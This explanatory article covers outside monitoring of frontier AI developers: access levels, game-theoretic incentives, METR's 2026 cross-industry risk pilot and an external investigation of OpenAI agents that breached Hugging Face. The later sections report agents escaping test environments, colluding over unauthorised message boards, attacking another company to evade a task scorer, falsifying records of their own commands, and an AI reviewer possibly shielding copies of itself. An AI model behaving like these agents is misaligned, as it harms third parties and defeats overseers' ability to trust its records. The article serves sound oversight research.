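# Neutral third-party access to AI developers for monitoring during competitive development

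## Why rival AI developers resist outside monitors, and what access consists of

Third-party monitoring of AI developers means giving outsiders access to the companies that train the most capable AI models, so that someone other than the company can judge how dangerous its models are and whether its precautions work. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A monitor is any outside person or body that examines a developer and does not take orders from it. Most monitors that AI companies have dealt with are evaluators, organisations that test models or review safety practices, such as the American non-profit METR, the research group Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. In October 2026 the access that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised outside experts was voluntary. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from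 going rogue* that the companies kept considerable control over what outsiders could see, which risks they investigated and what reached the public.

Most of the evidence about a model's risk lies inside the company that built it. A customer can put questions to the released product, with its safety filters switched on. The customer cannot see the version without those filters, the models that only the company's own staff use, the tests that went badly before release, or the argument over whether to release at all. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect this gap to widen, because developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house and may publish less about known risks for fear of instructing criminals. (Several of these researchers work for organisations that would carry out the audits they propose.)

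An AI developer holds the evidence about its own models and also gains from a favourable verdict on them. Holden Karnofsky helped to design Anthropic's original safety policy, which required the company to pause development if its models crossed certain thresholds before adequate safeguards were ready. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Karnofsky later described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, so his account is evidence of the pressure and not of a false verdict. Gallagher also reports that in August 2025 xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply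 to a coding model, and no outside body had the standing to decide whether it did.

Aviation shows how badly self-assessment can go wrong. Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the parts of its 737 MAX, under authority that the American regulator had delegated to it. Thirty-nine per cent of the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator perceived undue pressure from managers. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors must come from outside the company and have their own technical knowledge.

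### What a developer can open

A promise of access may mean anything from a login to a desk. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of material that an auditor might use. The main ones, together with the conditions that decide how much a monitor can do with them, are these:

| Item | What the monitor gets | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Answers to the monitor's own questions, sometimes from a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse | What the model can do when nothing holds it back |
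| Internals | The weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and activations (its internal signals as it runs) | Abilities or hidden behaviour that answers alone miss |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the model from different points in its training | When a behaviour first appeared |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning text that a model writes before its answer | Whether a poor result reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance |
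| Training data | The contents of the data and the rules for filtering them | What the model may have learned |
| Logs | Records of system activity, safety alerts and computing use | What happened in an incident; whether undeclared training took place |
| Documents | Internal test results, incident reports, board minutes | Whether the company followed its own policy |
| Premises | A workplace, company laptops, a seat in meetings | How decisions are made, and material that cannot leave the building |
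| Private talks with staff | Conversations with engineers and managers | Whether procedures work in practice as they do on paper |
| Time | Days, weeks or months | Anything that needs a new test or a second attempt |
| Right to publish | Freedom to report without the company's consent | What the public learns |

The length of access is easy to overlook. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for such models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, build tools suited to the model or repeat a test that failed. During a longer period, however, the developer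 may keep changing the model, so the version evaluators examined may differ from the one customers receive.

The right to publish can vary within a single company. UA.News reports in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that, under Anthropic's autumn 2026 arrangements, only evaluators on the lowest of three tiers needed permission to publish. Publication restrictions can also cover staff interviews. The terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* bar Apollo Research from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless Apollo can establish the finding by other means or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal confirmation of a fact, which the monitor may then cite. Developers also provide attestations in place of documents that a monitor never sees. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results,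 so METR had to rely on OpenAI's word for what those results were.

Brundage and colleagues rank audits in four levels by what a sceptic could still doubt afterwards. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks with a system and largely trust the company's statements. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but they cannot detect concealment. At the second, they work for months, rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, and can catch gaps between the company's policy and practice in the areas they sample. At the third, they must be able to monitor all major training runs and deployments continuously. The fourth is meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, and relies on tools such as hardware that produces cryptographic proof of how the company used it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the third and fourth levels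 not yet feasible.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Evaluators often use three terms to describe technical access. With black-box access, a monitor sends inputs to a model and sees only its outputs. With grey-box access, the monitor also sees some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, the monitor can see the model's weights and full internal activity.

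The level of access matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A monitor with black-box access who asks 1,000 times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). A monitor who can read the model's probabilities can calculate the likelihood of that answer directly. With white-box access, the monitor can also search the activations for signs of, say, dishonesty, or alter the model to see whether training removed an ability or only hid it. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the monitor do this through a controlled interface.

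The terms "black-box access" and "grey-box access" have no fixed definitions. Charnock and colleagues count checkpoints, helpful-only versions and raw chains of thought as black-box access, because the monitor still sees only what the model produces. Brundage and colleagues put chains of thought under grey-box access, and put helpful-only versions, source code and internal documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigating incidents, defines grey-box access as having the records of a system in use, such as its logs, its standing instructions and the traces of its actions, with no view of the model's internals. A developer that announces "grey-box access" therefore tells the public little unless it lists what that access includes. By any of these definitions, deeper access was rare at the end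 of 2025, and most evaluators had only black-box access.

### Neutral and independent monitors

A monitor is neutral if it takes no side among the rivals and serves none of their interests. A monitor is independent if the developer it examines does not control its money, staff, methods or conclusions. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had each assessed the safety of the other's models. Anthropic was arguably independent as a monitor of OpenAI, because OpenAI did not pay Anthropic's testers or write their conclusions. But Anthropic was not neutral, because it sold a competing product and stood to gain from any weakness it found.

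Neutrality matters to the company being monitored, because a monitor with a stake in a rival might exaggerate faults or pass secrets to that rival. Independence matters more to the public, who need to know that the company could not have bought or blocked the result. Independence is hard to secure while access depends on the company's goodwill, because even an evaluator who receives the same fee whatever it finds may fear that a harsh report will end the relationship. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a search for ways of paying auditors without going through the companies they examine. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it before Enron collapsed.

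### A game between two companies

Admitting monitors can disadvantage a company in several ways. Testing can delay a release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer which waits may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Staff must set up secure access and answer questions. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. The monitors may also find a problem that goes undetected at a rival. The fee matters least. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that the lightest kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the deepest several million dollars a year, which are small sums for companies valued at hundreds of billions.

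A simple game shows how these drawbacks can lead two companies to refuse monitors even when both would prefer that both admit them. The numbers are only illustrative. Companies A and B each decide whether to admit monitors, without knowing what the other will do. If both admit them, each gains 2, because customers and governments trust the whole industry more and neither company has lost ground. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one does, it gets −3 and its rival gets 3. In each cell, A's result comes first.

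| | B admits | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A admits** | 2, 2 | −3, 3 |
| **A refuses** | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

If developer B admits monitors, developer A gets a payoff of 2 by admitting them too and 3 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets −3 by admitting them and 0 by refusing. A does better by refusing in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for B. Both therefore refuse and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had admitted monitors. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described a similar predicament when he told *TIME* that the company had dropped its binding promise to pause because it could not make commitments alone with competitors "blazing ahead".

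One remedy is a penalty for refusing. With a penalty of 4 the table becomes:

| | B admits | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A admits** | 2, 2 | −3, −1 |
| **A refuses** | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

Now A does better by admitting monitors whatever B does (2 against −1, or −3 against −4), and so does B. A penalty above 1 is enough to keep a company open once its rival has opened, but only a penalty above 3 makes it worth opening first. Between 1 and 3, two outcomes are stable, one with both companies open and one with both closed, so an industry that starts closed can stay closed. A penalty of 4 that the authorities impose only half the time averages 2, which falls in this range.

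The other remedy is a contract under which neither company opens unless both do. If both sign, both admit monitors and each gets 2. If either declines, both stay closed and each gets 0. Signing can never leave a company worse off than declining, because it can no longer end up open alone and get −3. The contract is a weaker incentive than the penalty, because a company that expects its rival to decline gains nothing by signing.

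The contract also has to hold after both companies sign it. A company that signs and then hides its worst evidence gets close to the payoff of 3 while its rival gets the −3, so each side needs to see that the other has really given access. The theory behind such conditional promises assumes this visibility. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes games in which each player acts through a commitment device, in effect a computer program, that the other player can inspect. Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma can then be stable. Rival companies cannot inspect each other in this way, but a monitor working inside both could tell each that the other was keeping its side of the contract, provided that both trusted it to share nothing else.

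All of this depends on both companies being better off open to monitors than closed to them, which some executives may doubt. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who both develop unsafely earn more each round than two who both develop safely. The game is a dilemma only if the payoffs include the accumulated risk of disaster. Safe play by both is worth 59 in total, and unsafe play by both is worth 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster, so mutual safety is worth more once the risk exceeds about 13 per cent. Two companies that estimate a lower risk would see little reason to sign an access agreement.

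Economic models of the race are also relevant, although in them companies choose how fast to develop, not whether to admit monitors. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two firms struggle more to sustain a slower pace when each can hide its internal capabilities until it releases a product. That gives each firm a reason to want monitors at the other. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that when one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so a rule binding all of them achieves much more. Gan's model also suggests that audits can reduce risk by improving precautions but do not slow the race as long as each company gains as much from speed as before. His figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of any real company's risk.

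### When openness pays

Competition might also encourage developers to accept outside monitors. A developer that passes a strict outside examination can use the result to reassure hospitals, banks and government buyers, as well as insurers who would otherwise refuse to cover it. It may also attract staff who care about safety and gain political goodwill before legislators write rules. Brundage and colleagues expect audited developers to gain such an advantage. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation whose mark appears on 22 billion products a year, to show that companies will pay for certification when buyers avoid goods without it. They also acknowledge the danger that, if only some developers take part, only the careful ones will bear the costs.

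In the two-company game, a reward for openness works like a penalty for refusal, with the same thresholds. If admitting monitors brings in extra business worth more than 3, a company will open first. If the reward is between 1 and 3, it will open only after its rival does. Something similar happened in September 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's pledge to admit evaluators with one of his own. thezvi judged that the agreements OpenAI signed that November fell short of his pledge, and a pledge is easier to match than the access itself.

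Theory only partly supports the hopeful view. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The language model provider may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of the safety it adds. The developers that monitors want access to correspond to this provider, but the paper assumes there is only one, so it does not cover rivalry between developers.

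### The informal tests of 2023 and 2024

Outside testing began on the companies' terms. In the first half of 2023 METR, then a project of the Alignment Research Center, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. It worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right or duty to report its findings outside the companies, and no one had formally committed to considering its results when deciding on release. It could not train GPT-4 further to bring out hidden abilities, and it never had the final version, which was more capable in some relevant respects. METR later asked people not to say it had audited either model, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight.

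In 2024, Google paid external groups, which it did not name, to test Gemini 1.5 Pro. The groups had several weeks with a version from that February, chose their own methods and could turn the safety filters down or off. They had only black-box access, and they checked in regularly with Google's teams to present their work and get suggestions for further tests.

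## One evaluator inside four rival companies: the METR pilot of early 2026

In February 2026 METR began examining four competing developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR its most capable internal models and confidential information about how it used them. METR published a single report on all four on 19 May. It described the report as the first cross-industry assessment of misalignment risk from developers' internal AI agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running software, and it is misaligned if it pursues goals its developer did not intend.

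METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) focuses on the danger of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run by themselves without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that between 16 February and 16 March 2026 the agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. METR also found that the companies' internal safeguards varied in quality and had weaknesses.

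### Recruiting the four companies

METR had announced its plan in late 2025. Its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, proposes regular assessments of each company as a whole, which METR would combine into public assessments of the industry. Most earlier outside tests had covered a single model around the time of its release. METR wrote that its work on OpenAI's GPT-5 had inspired it to extend risk assessment across the industry.

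Examining a company is a better way to judge misalignment than examining a product, because an agent in internal use can misbehave before any pre-release test begins. For this reason, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes periodic company assessments as much more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. Tests scheduled independently of releases also need not delay a launch, which removes one commercial objection to monitors.

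The companies did not have to pay METR, which says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though developers have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text by which they normally charge for use. A company that disliked METR's conclusions therefore could not respond by cutting its fee. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

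METR designed the exercise and sought to apply it to the whole industry. This partly addresses a concern that NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* attributes to experts, that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. In the pilot, no company sought out a lenient evaluator of its own, but each could still refuse METR, which had no power to compel them.

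### From internal models to a public report

Each company gave METR access to the most capable model or models it was using internally at the time, including their raw chains of thought. Developers often show outsiders only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. METR ran its own tests on the models, so it did not have to rely on the companies' results to judge the models' abilities.

The companies also gave METR information that no test of a model could provide, including how their staff used AI agents, how they monitored those agents and how fast their work was progressing. They privately reported incidents in which agents had misbehaved. METR combined these with incidents from public documents and its own tests, for a total of 44, according to The Decoder. In some of the incidents, agents broke out of restricted test environments, fabricated results or tried to hide what they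 had done.

Some of the most useful information concerned the models' architecture, the internal design that determines how a model processes text. METR wanted to know whether people reading a model's chain of thought could expect to catch it planning something harmful. They could not rely on this if the model could reason at length without writing anything down. METR concluded from the architecture information that none of the four companies' most capable models could do long step-by-step reasoning without a chain of thought. METR could publish that conclusion without publishing the designs behind it. Because the conclusion was the same for all four companies, it gave none of them a clue to what a rival did differently.

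METR relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. A developer might train a model to write clear, harmless-looking reasoning that would reassure a reader without showing how the model reached its answer. A false or careless statement could therefore have undermined METR's view of how well monitoring worked, although METR also ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be.

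METR next wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR regarded these terms as a meaningful improvement, because under some earlier arrangements it had to submit its evaluation reports for review and approval. It sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, and in response to their comments it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

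METR's public announcement, which appears in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, stated that participants "had no editorial control". This is true of METR's conclusions, which no company could rewrite or block, but less true of the evidence, because a company could remove or anonymise any non-public fact about itself. If that fact supported one of METR's conclusions, the public would see the conclusion with less support.

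METR tried to deal with this in a short statement at the start of the report, where it wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR alone judged what was important, and it called that judgement subjective. It also disclosed that companies had removed a number of interesting details supporting its main claims, and that it had not marked these removals because the details fell below its threshold for importance. Readers therefore know that some supporting evidence is missing, but not where it was or which company removed it.

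In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra explains why such details matter even when the conclusion holds without them. Cotra, who worked on a later METR investigation and was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own view. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders cannot distinguish a tough investigation from a friendly one. She also argues that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications, because competitors face social and legal obstacles to sharing details in private. Redacting a company's secrets may therefore also prevent its rivals from learning about useful precautions. Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible when evaluators have limited time and companies have intellectual property to protect.

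### The silent exit

Until a company approved disclosing any of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot for any reason without the public learning it had taken part. METR called this the option to "exit silently".

The option to leave quietly makes joining easier, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company puts the chance of an embarrassing finding at one in four. It expects to gain 2 from a report without one and to lose 8 from a report with one. If it cannot leave, joining is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 8 = −0.5, so it stays out. If it can leave quietly when METR finds something embarrassing, it loses only the staff time it has spent, say 1. Joining is then worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25, so it joins.

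A company that would withdraw over embarrassing findings appears in the report only if the evaluator found none. If five companies start and the one with the worst problems leaves, readers see four companies in reasonable order and cannot tell that there was a fifth. A report meant to describe the risk from the whole industry would then understate it, even if every sentence about the remaining four were correct.

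METR's list of participants doesn't show whether anything like this happened. xAI, for example, has supplied METR with access and tokens for other work but is not among the four. xAI may have declined, or METR may not have invited it. No public evidence suggests that xAI joined and then left, but the terms of the pilot would have kept such a departure out of the report.

The four companies that remained did so even though the findings included deceptive behaviour by AI agents and the conclusion that a small rogue deployment was plausible, so the option to withdraw did not keep bad news out of the report. It may have helped that companies could ask METR to anonymise non-public information, so that some of the embarrassment fell on the industry as a whole rather than on one named company.

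The right to withdraw gives companies some power even if none of them uses it. METR wanted a report on several leading developers, and each company could withdraw all of its confidential evidence until it had approved its disclosures. An evaluator in that position has a reason to give way on a disputed redaction even if the company makes no threat. The timing also favoured the last company to decide, because a company that had approved some of its information for publication could no longer leave silently, while a rival that had approved nothing still could.

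METR could have published how many companies, if any, left the pilot, without naming them. This would have shown whether the final four were the only ones that began. But there are so few developers of this size that observers might have guessed which ones had left, and a company worried about embarrassment would have known this before it joined.

### What dealt with rivalry and what relied on goodwill

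The private reports addressed the most obvious source of distrust, because no company had to show its models or incidents to a competitor. Each dealt separately with METR, which competed with none of them. The day after the assessment window opened, METR published an account of how it protects confidential information. METR could use confidential information from all four companies in one assessment, which the companies could hardly have done among themselves. Cotra notes that people have tried private evidence-sharing between developers and found it very difficult.

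Assessing all the companies over the same period also helped, because none had to face questions about its internal agents alone while competitors kept silent about theirs. Having several participants also made anonymity more effective. When METR describes an incident without naming the company, each of the other participants can rule itself out. That leaves three possible companies when there are four participants, but if there were only two, the rival would know at once whose incident it was. Every silent departure would therefore have weakened the protection of the companies that stayed.

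METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. This meant that no company got a ranking to use in advertising against the others, but it also removed much of the commercial reward for being careful, because customers could not easily tell from the report which company had the better precautions.

These arrangements were not a contract under which each company gives access only if its rivals do. METR's account doesn't say that a company that withdrew would lose anything, or that its withdrawal would release the others from their commitments. The companies also gave different amounts of access. In a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started, a METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems. METR discussed some of the results for the first time in the joint report, so Anthropic exposed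 more of its weaknesses than the pilot required. METR hoped for similar projects at other companies, and in October 2026 it published the results of one at OpenAI.

METR relied on the companies' goodwill for their participation and for the completeness of what they reported about themselves. It could test a model it had received, but it had no power to search for an incident that a company had left out.

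METR was unusually frank about how this dependence affected its conduct. It wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had influenced the pilot's design, including the offer of a silent exit. It had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, so it let some pass that it might otherwise have challenged. In some cases it had also left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

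Any careful author might leave out a weak and marginal claim, but METR had a motive to find unflattering claims weak or marginal, and readers cannot examine the ones it dropped. METR stood by its conclusions and said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A reader who commented on its summary wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR can pay its researchers with donations, but this reduces its dependence on the developers only a little, because it still needs them to provide access to their unreleased models.

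METR sought firmer terms in October 2026. NDTV reports that it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared under terms that let METR disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them.

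When METR published the pilot's results in May, it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The original four companies would find it harder to drop out quietly in a second round, because their names are now public. If a later report covered only three of them, readers would notice and could ask the fourth to explain.

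## Investigating the Hugging Face breach: outsiders admitted after an incident

In July 2026, two months after METR published its pilot report, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with some of the agents' usual safeguards switched off. It meant the agents to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat on the exercises. Most ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release.

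OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the breach: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices in three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. They took no fee, in line with METR's usual terms, but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) call this the only external investigation of the breach and note that the breach did not trigger California's incident-reporting law. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI had also engaged the security company CrowdStrike, but as an adviser to validate the findings of OpenAI's own inquiry.

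### The questions OpenAI agreed to

On 28 July METR had published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which proposes what questions an investigation should answer, what access it might need and how to share the findings. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious in depth. The central questions would be what "motives" lay behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them.

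The next day the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six of them closely matched questions in METR's post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three of METR's topics.

| Question | In METR's post of 28 July | In the OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | Yes | Yes |
| What instructions did the agents have? | Yes | Yes |
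| What did they do, and in what order? | Yes | Yes |
| How did they reason? | Yes | Yes |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes | Yes |
| Did they work together? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the exercises themselves contribute to the misbehaviour? | No close equivalent | Yes, at OpenAI's request |
| Was the behaviour part of a wider pattern? | Yes | No |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Yes | No |
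| How did the behaviour arise in training, and how could OpenAI correct it? | Yes | No |

The investigators could describe what had happened in July, but they could say little about what similar agents might do next. To learn whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances, an investigator would normally rerun the model under those circumstances. But the three could not query the prototype, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

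OpenAI provided a great deal of text and computing power, but these may be poor substitutes for access to the model. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits in which they varied how much of a model's internals an auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how much computing power it had. Questions and computing power mattered more than access to the internals for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off a false answer as the model's own. None of these tasks resembles reconstructing an incident, so the results only suggest where extra data would not make up for limited access.

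OpenAI also set the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. It chose the start date because an agent gained administrator access to an internal software store that day, and the end date because that was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the material the investigators saw came from 7 July or later. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI staff disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either of these activities. They also had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its planned remedies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company has since begun monitoring its agents' reasoning and tool use more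 closely, but the outside investigation provides no evidence on whether that would prevent another breach.

A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that the investigators should have asked for the earlier records and withdrawn publicly if OpenAI refused. Withdrawing might have lost OpenAI some credit, but it would also have left the public with only the company's account of its agents' behaviour.

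### Why two days became six

The original plan allowed two days on site. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which recorded what individual agents had thought and done. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts, along with the full contents of the agents' main message board, which arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how much was missing.

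On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. They were willing to continue without it if they could describe the gaps clearly, and OpenAI at first preferred that because collecting everything would take a lot of time. On their second visit, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board to measure how much they were missing. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack. They searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 and found three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

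OpenAI then collected nearly 1,200 transcripts using a simple search that the investigators could understand and check, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators could now link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their set, although some transcripts were missing short stretches of activity. They learned only on this third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying records of their own actions. A report based on the two days originally planned would probably have omitted this.

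The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could tell the public that their evidence was incomplete. That prospect probably helped persuade OpenAI to invite them back a third time to address the limitation. OpenAI may also have wanted their findings for its own inquiry, which was still under way. The investigators still had to trust OpenAI on several points, including its attestations that the transcripts were unredacted and that no critical step had taken place between 26 June and 6 July, a period from which they saw only one transcript.

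### What the investigators found

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although early accounts, including The Decoder's, described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the exercises. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, a flaw that ExploitGym's creators estimate affects 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. The agents worked out within hours how to generate the correct answers. But they had read the creators' paper and believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they attacked Hugging Face for clues to evading this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

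The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but this very rarely stopped them. The investigators searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified records in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out more skilful falsification, which would have been harder to detect. A monitor in this position has to consider whether the AI agents altered the evidence as well as whether the company withheld any. In October METR argued in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that the tools for observing AI systems should receive the same protection as critical security infrastructure.

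### AI agents as readers of the evidence

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked samples of the results. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The team ran twelve searches of the full set of transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, but didn't have time to read and use much of the output from three of them, including one on evading security checks.

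Some of the agents' mistakes were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records.

Other mistakes favoured the agents under investigation. One attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader's review suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the agents the model was judging were copies of itself. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis but were not confident that they would have.

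Some findings depended on this reading more than others. The investigators could use the message board to check whether the transcripts were complete, and they checked their reconstructed times against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. Their account of the agents' reasons relies more on passages that AI readers selected and summarised, and they warned that this account might be too charitable.

LessWrong readers asked whether the team could have used another company's model, such as Anthropic's Claude. This would have reduced the risk of a model protecting its own copies, but sending the transcripts to Anthropic's servers would have exposed OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. A capable model that anyone can download could have run on OpenAI's own computers without that exposure.

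### OpenAI's changes to the report

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators submitted their first draft on 1 August and greatly expanded versions on 7 and 19 August. OpenAI commented on each, and in response they corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Their published timeline gives the dates of these exchanges but doesn't show what wording changed, so readers cannot tell whether they softened any criticism.

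OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the prototype, some figures about the scale of the tests, and details of how the investigators had allowed for interruptions in the transcripts. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private report. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with special brackets. They sometimes did not know what a passage meant, and readers who have only the paraphrase cannot interpret the original for themselves. As in the pilot, the public report began with a statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

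OpenAI saw successive drafts of the outside report and drew on the investigation when writing its own report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their remit did not include confirming its claims.

The investigators also acknowledged that a worry had affected their judgement during drafting and redaction: their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They stood by their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong thought that nobody should call the report independent, and wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes. The investigators' funding and employment were independent of OpenAI, but their methods were much less so, because OpenAI decided which period they could study, supplied all the data and controlled how much of the evidence they could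 publish.

### Anthropic's fourth incident

The Decoder, citing METR, reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from restricted test environments to cheat on tasks. While gathering transcripts for a METR inquiry into these incidents, Anthropic reportedly found a fourth incident that an earlier search had missed.

If that account is right, the prospect of an outside reader may have made the company search more carefully. Staff searching for their own purposes can stop once they think they understand the problem, but an outsider may later ask why a particular case was missing. However, a second search often finds more than the first because people know better what to look for, and one case is not enough to show which explanation is right. The OpenAI investigation provides firmer evidence because the outsiders measured how much was missing before the company collected more.

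In both cases the company searched its own records. At OpenAI, the investigators could check the result by comparing the transcripts with a second record, the message board. Without a similar second record, METR would find it hard to tell whether Anthropic had missed a fifth incident.

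## Anthropic and METR: access like that of an employee

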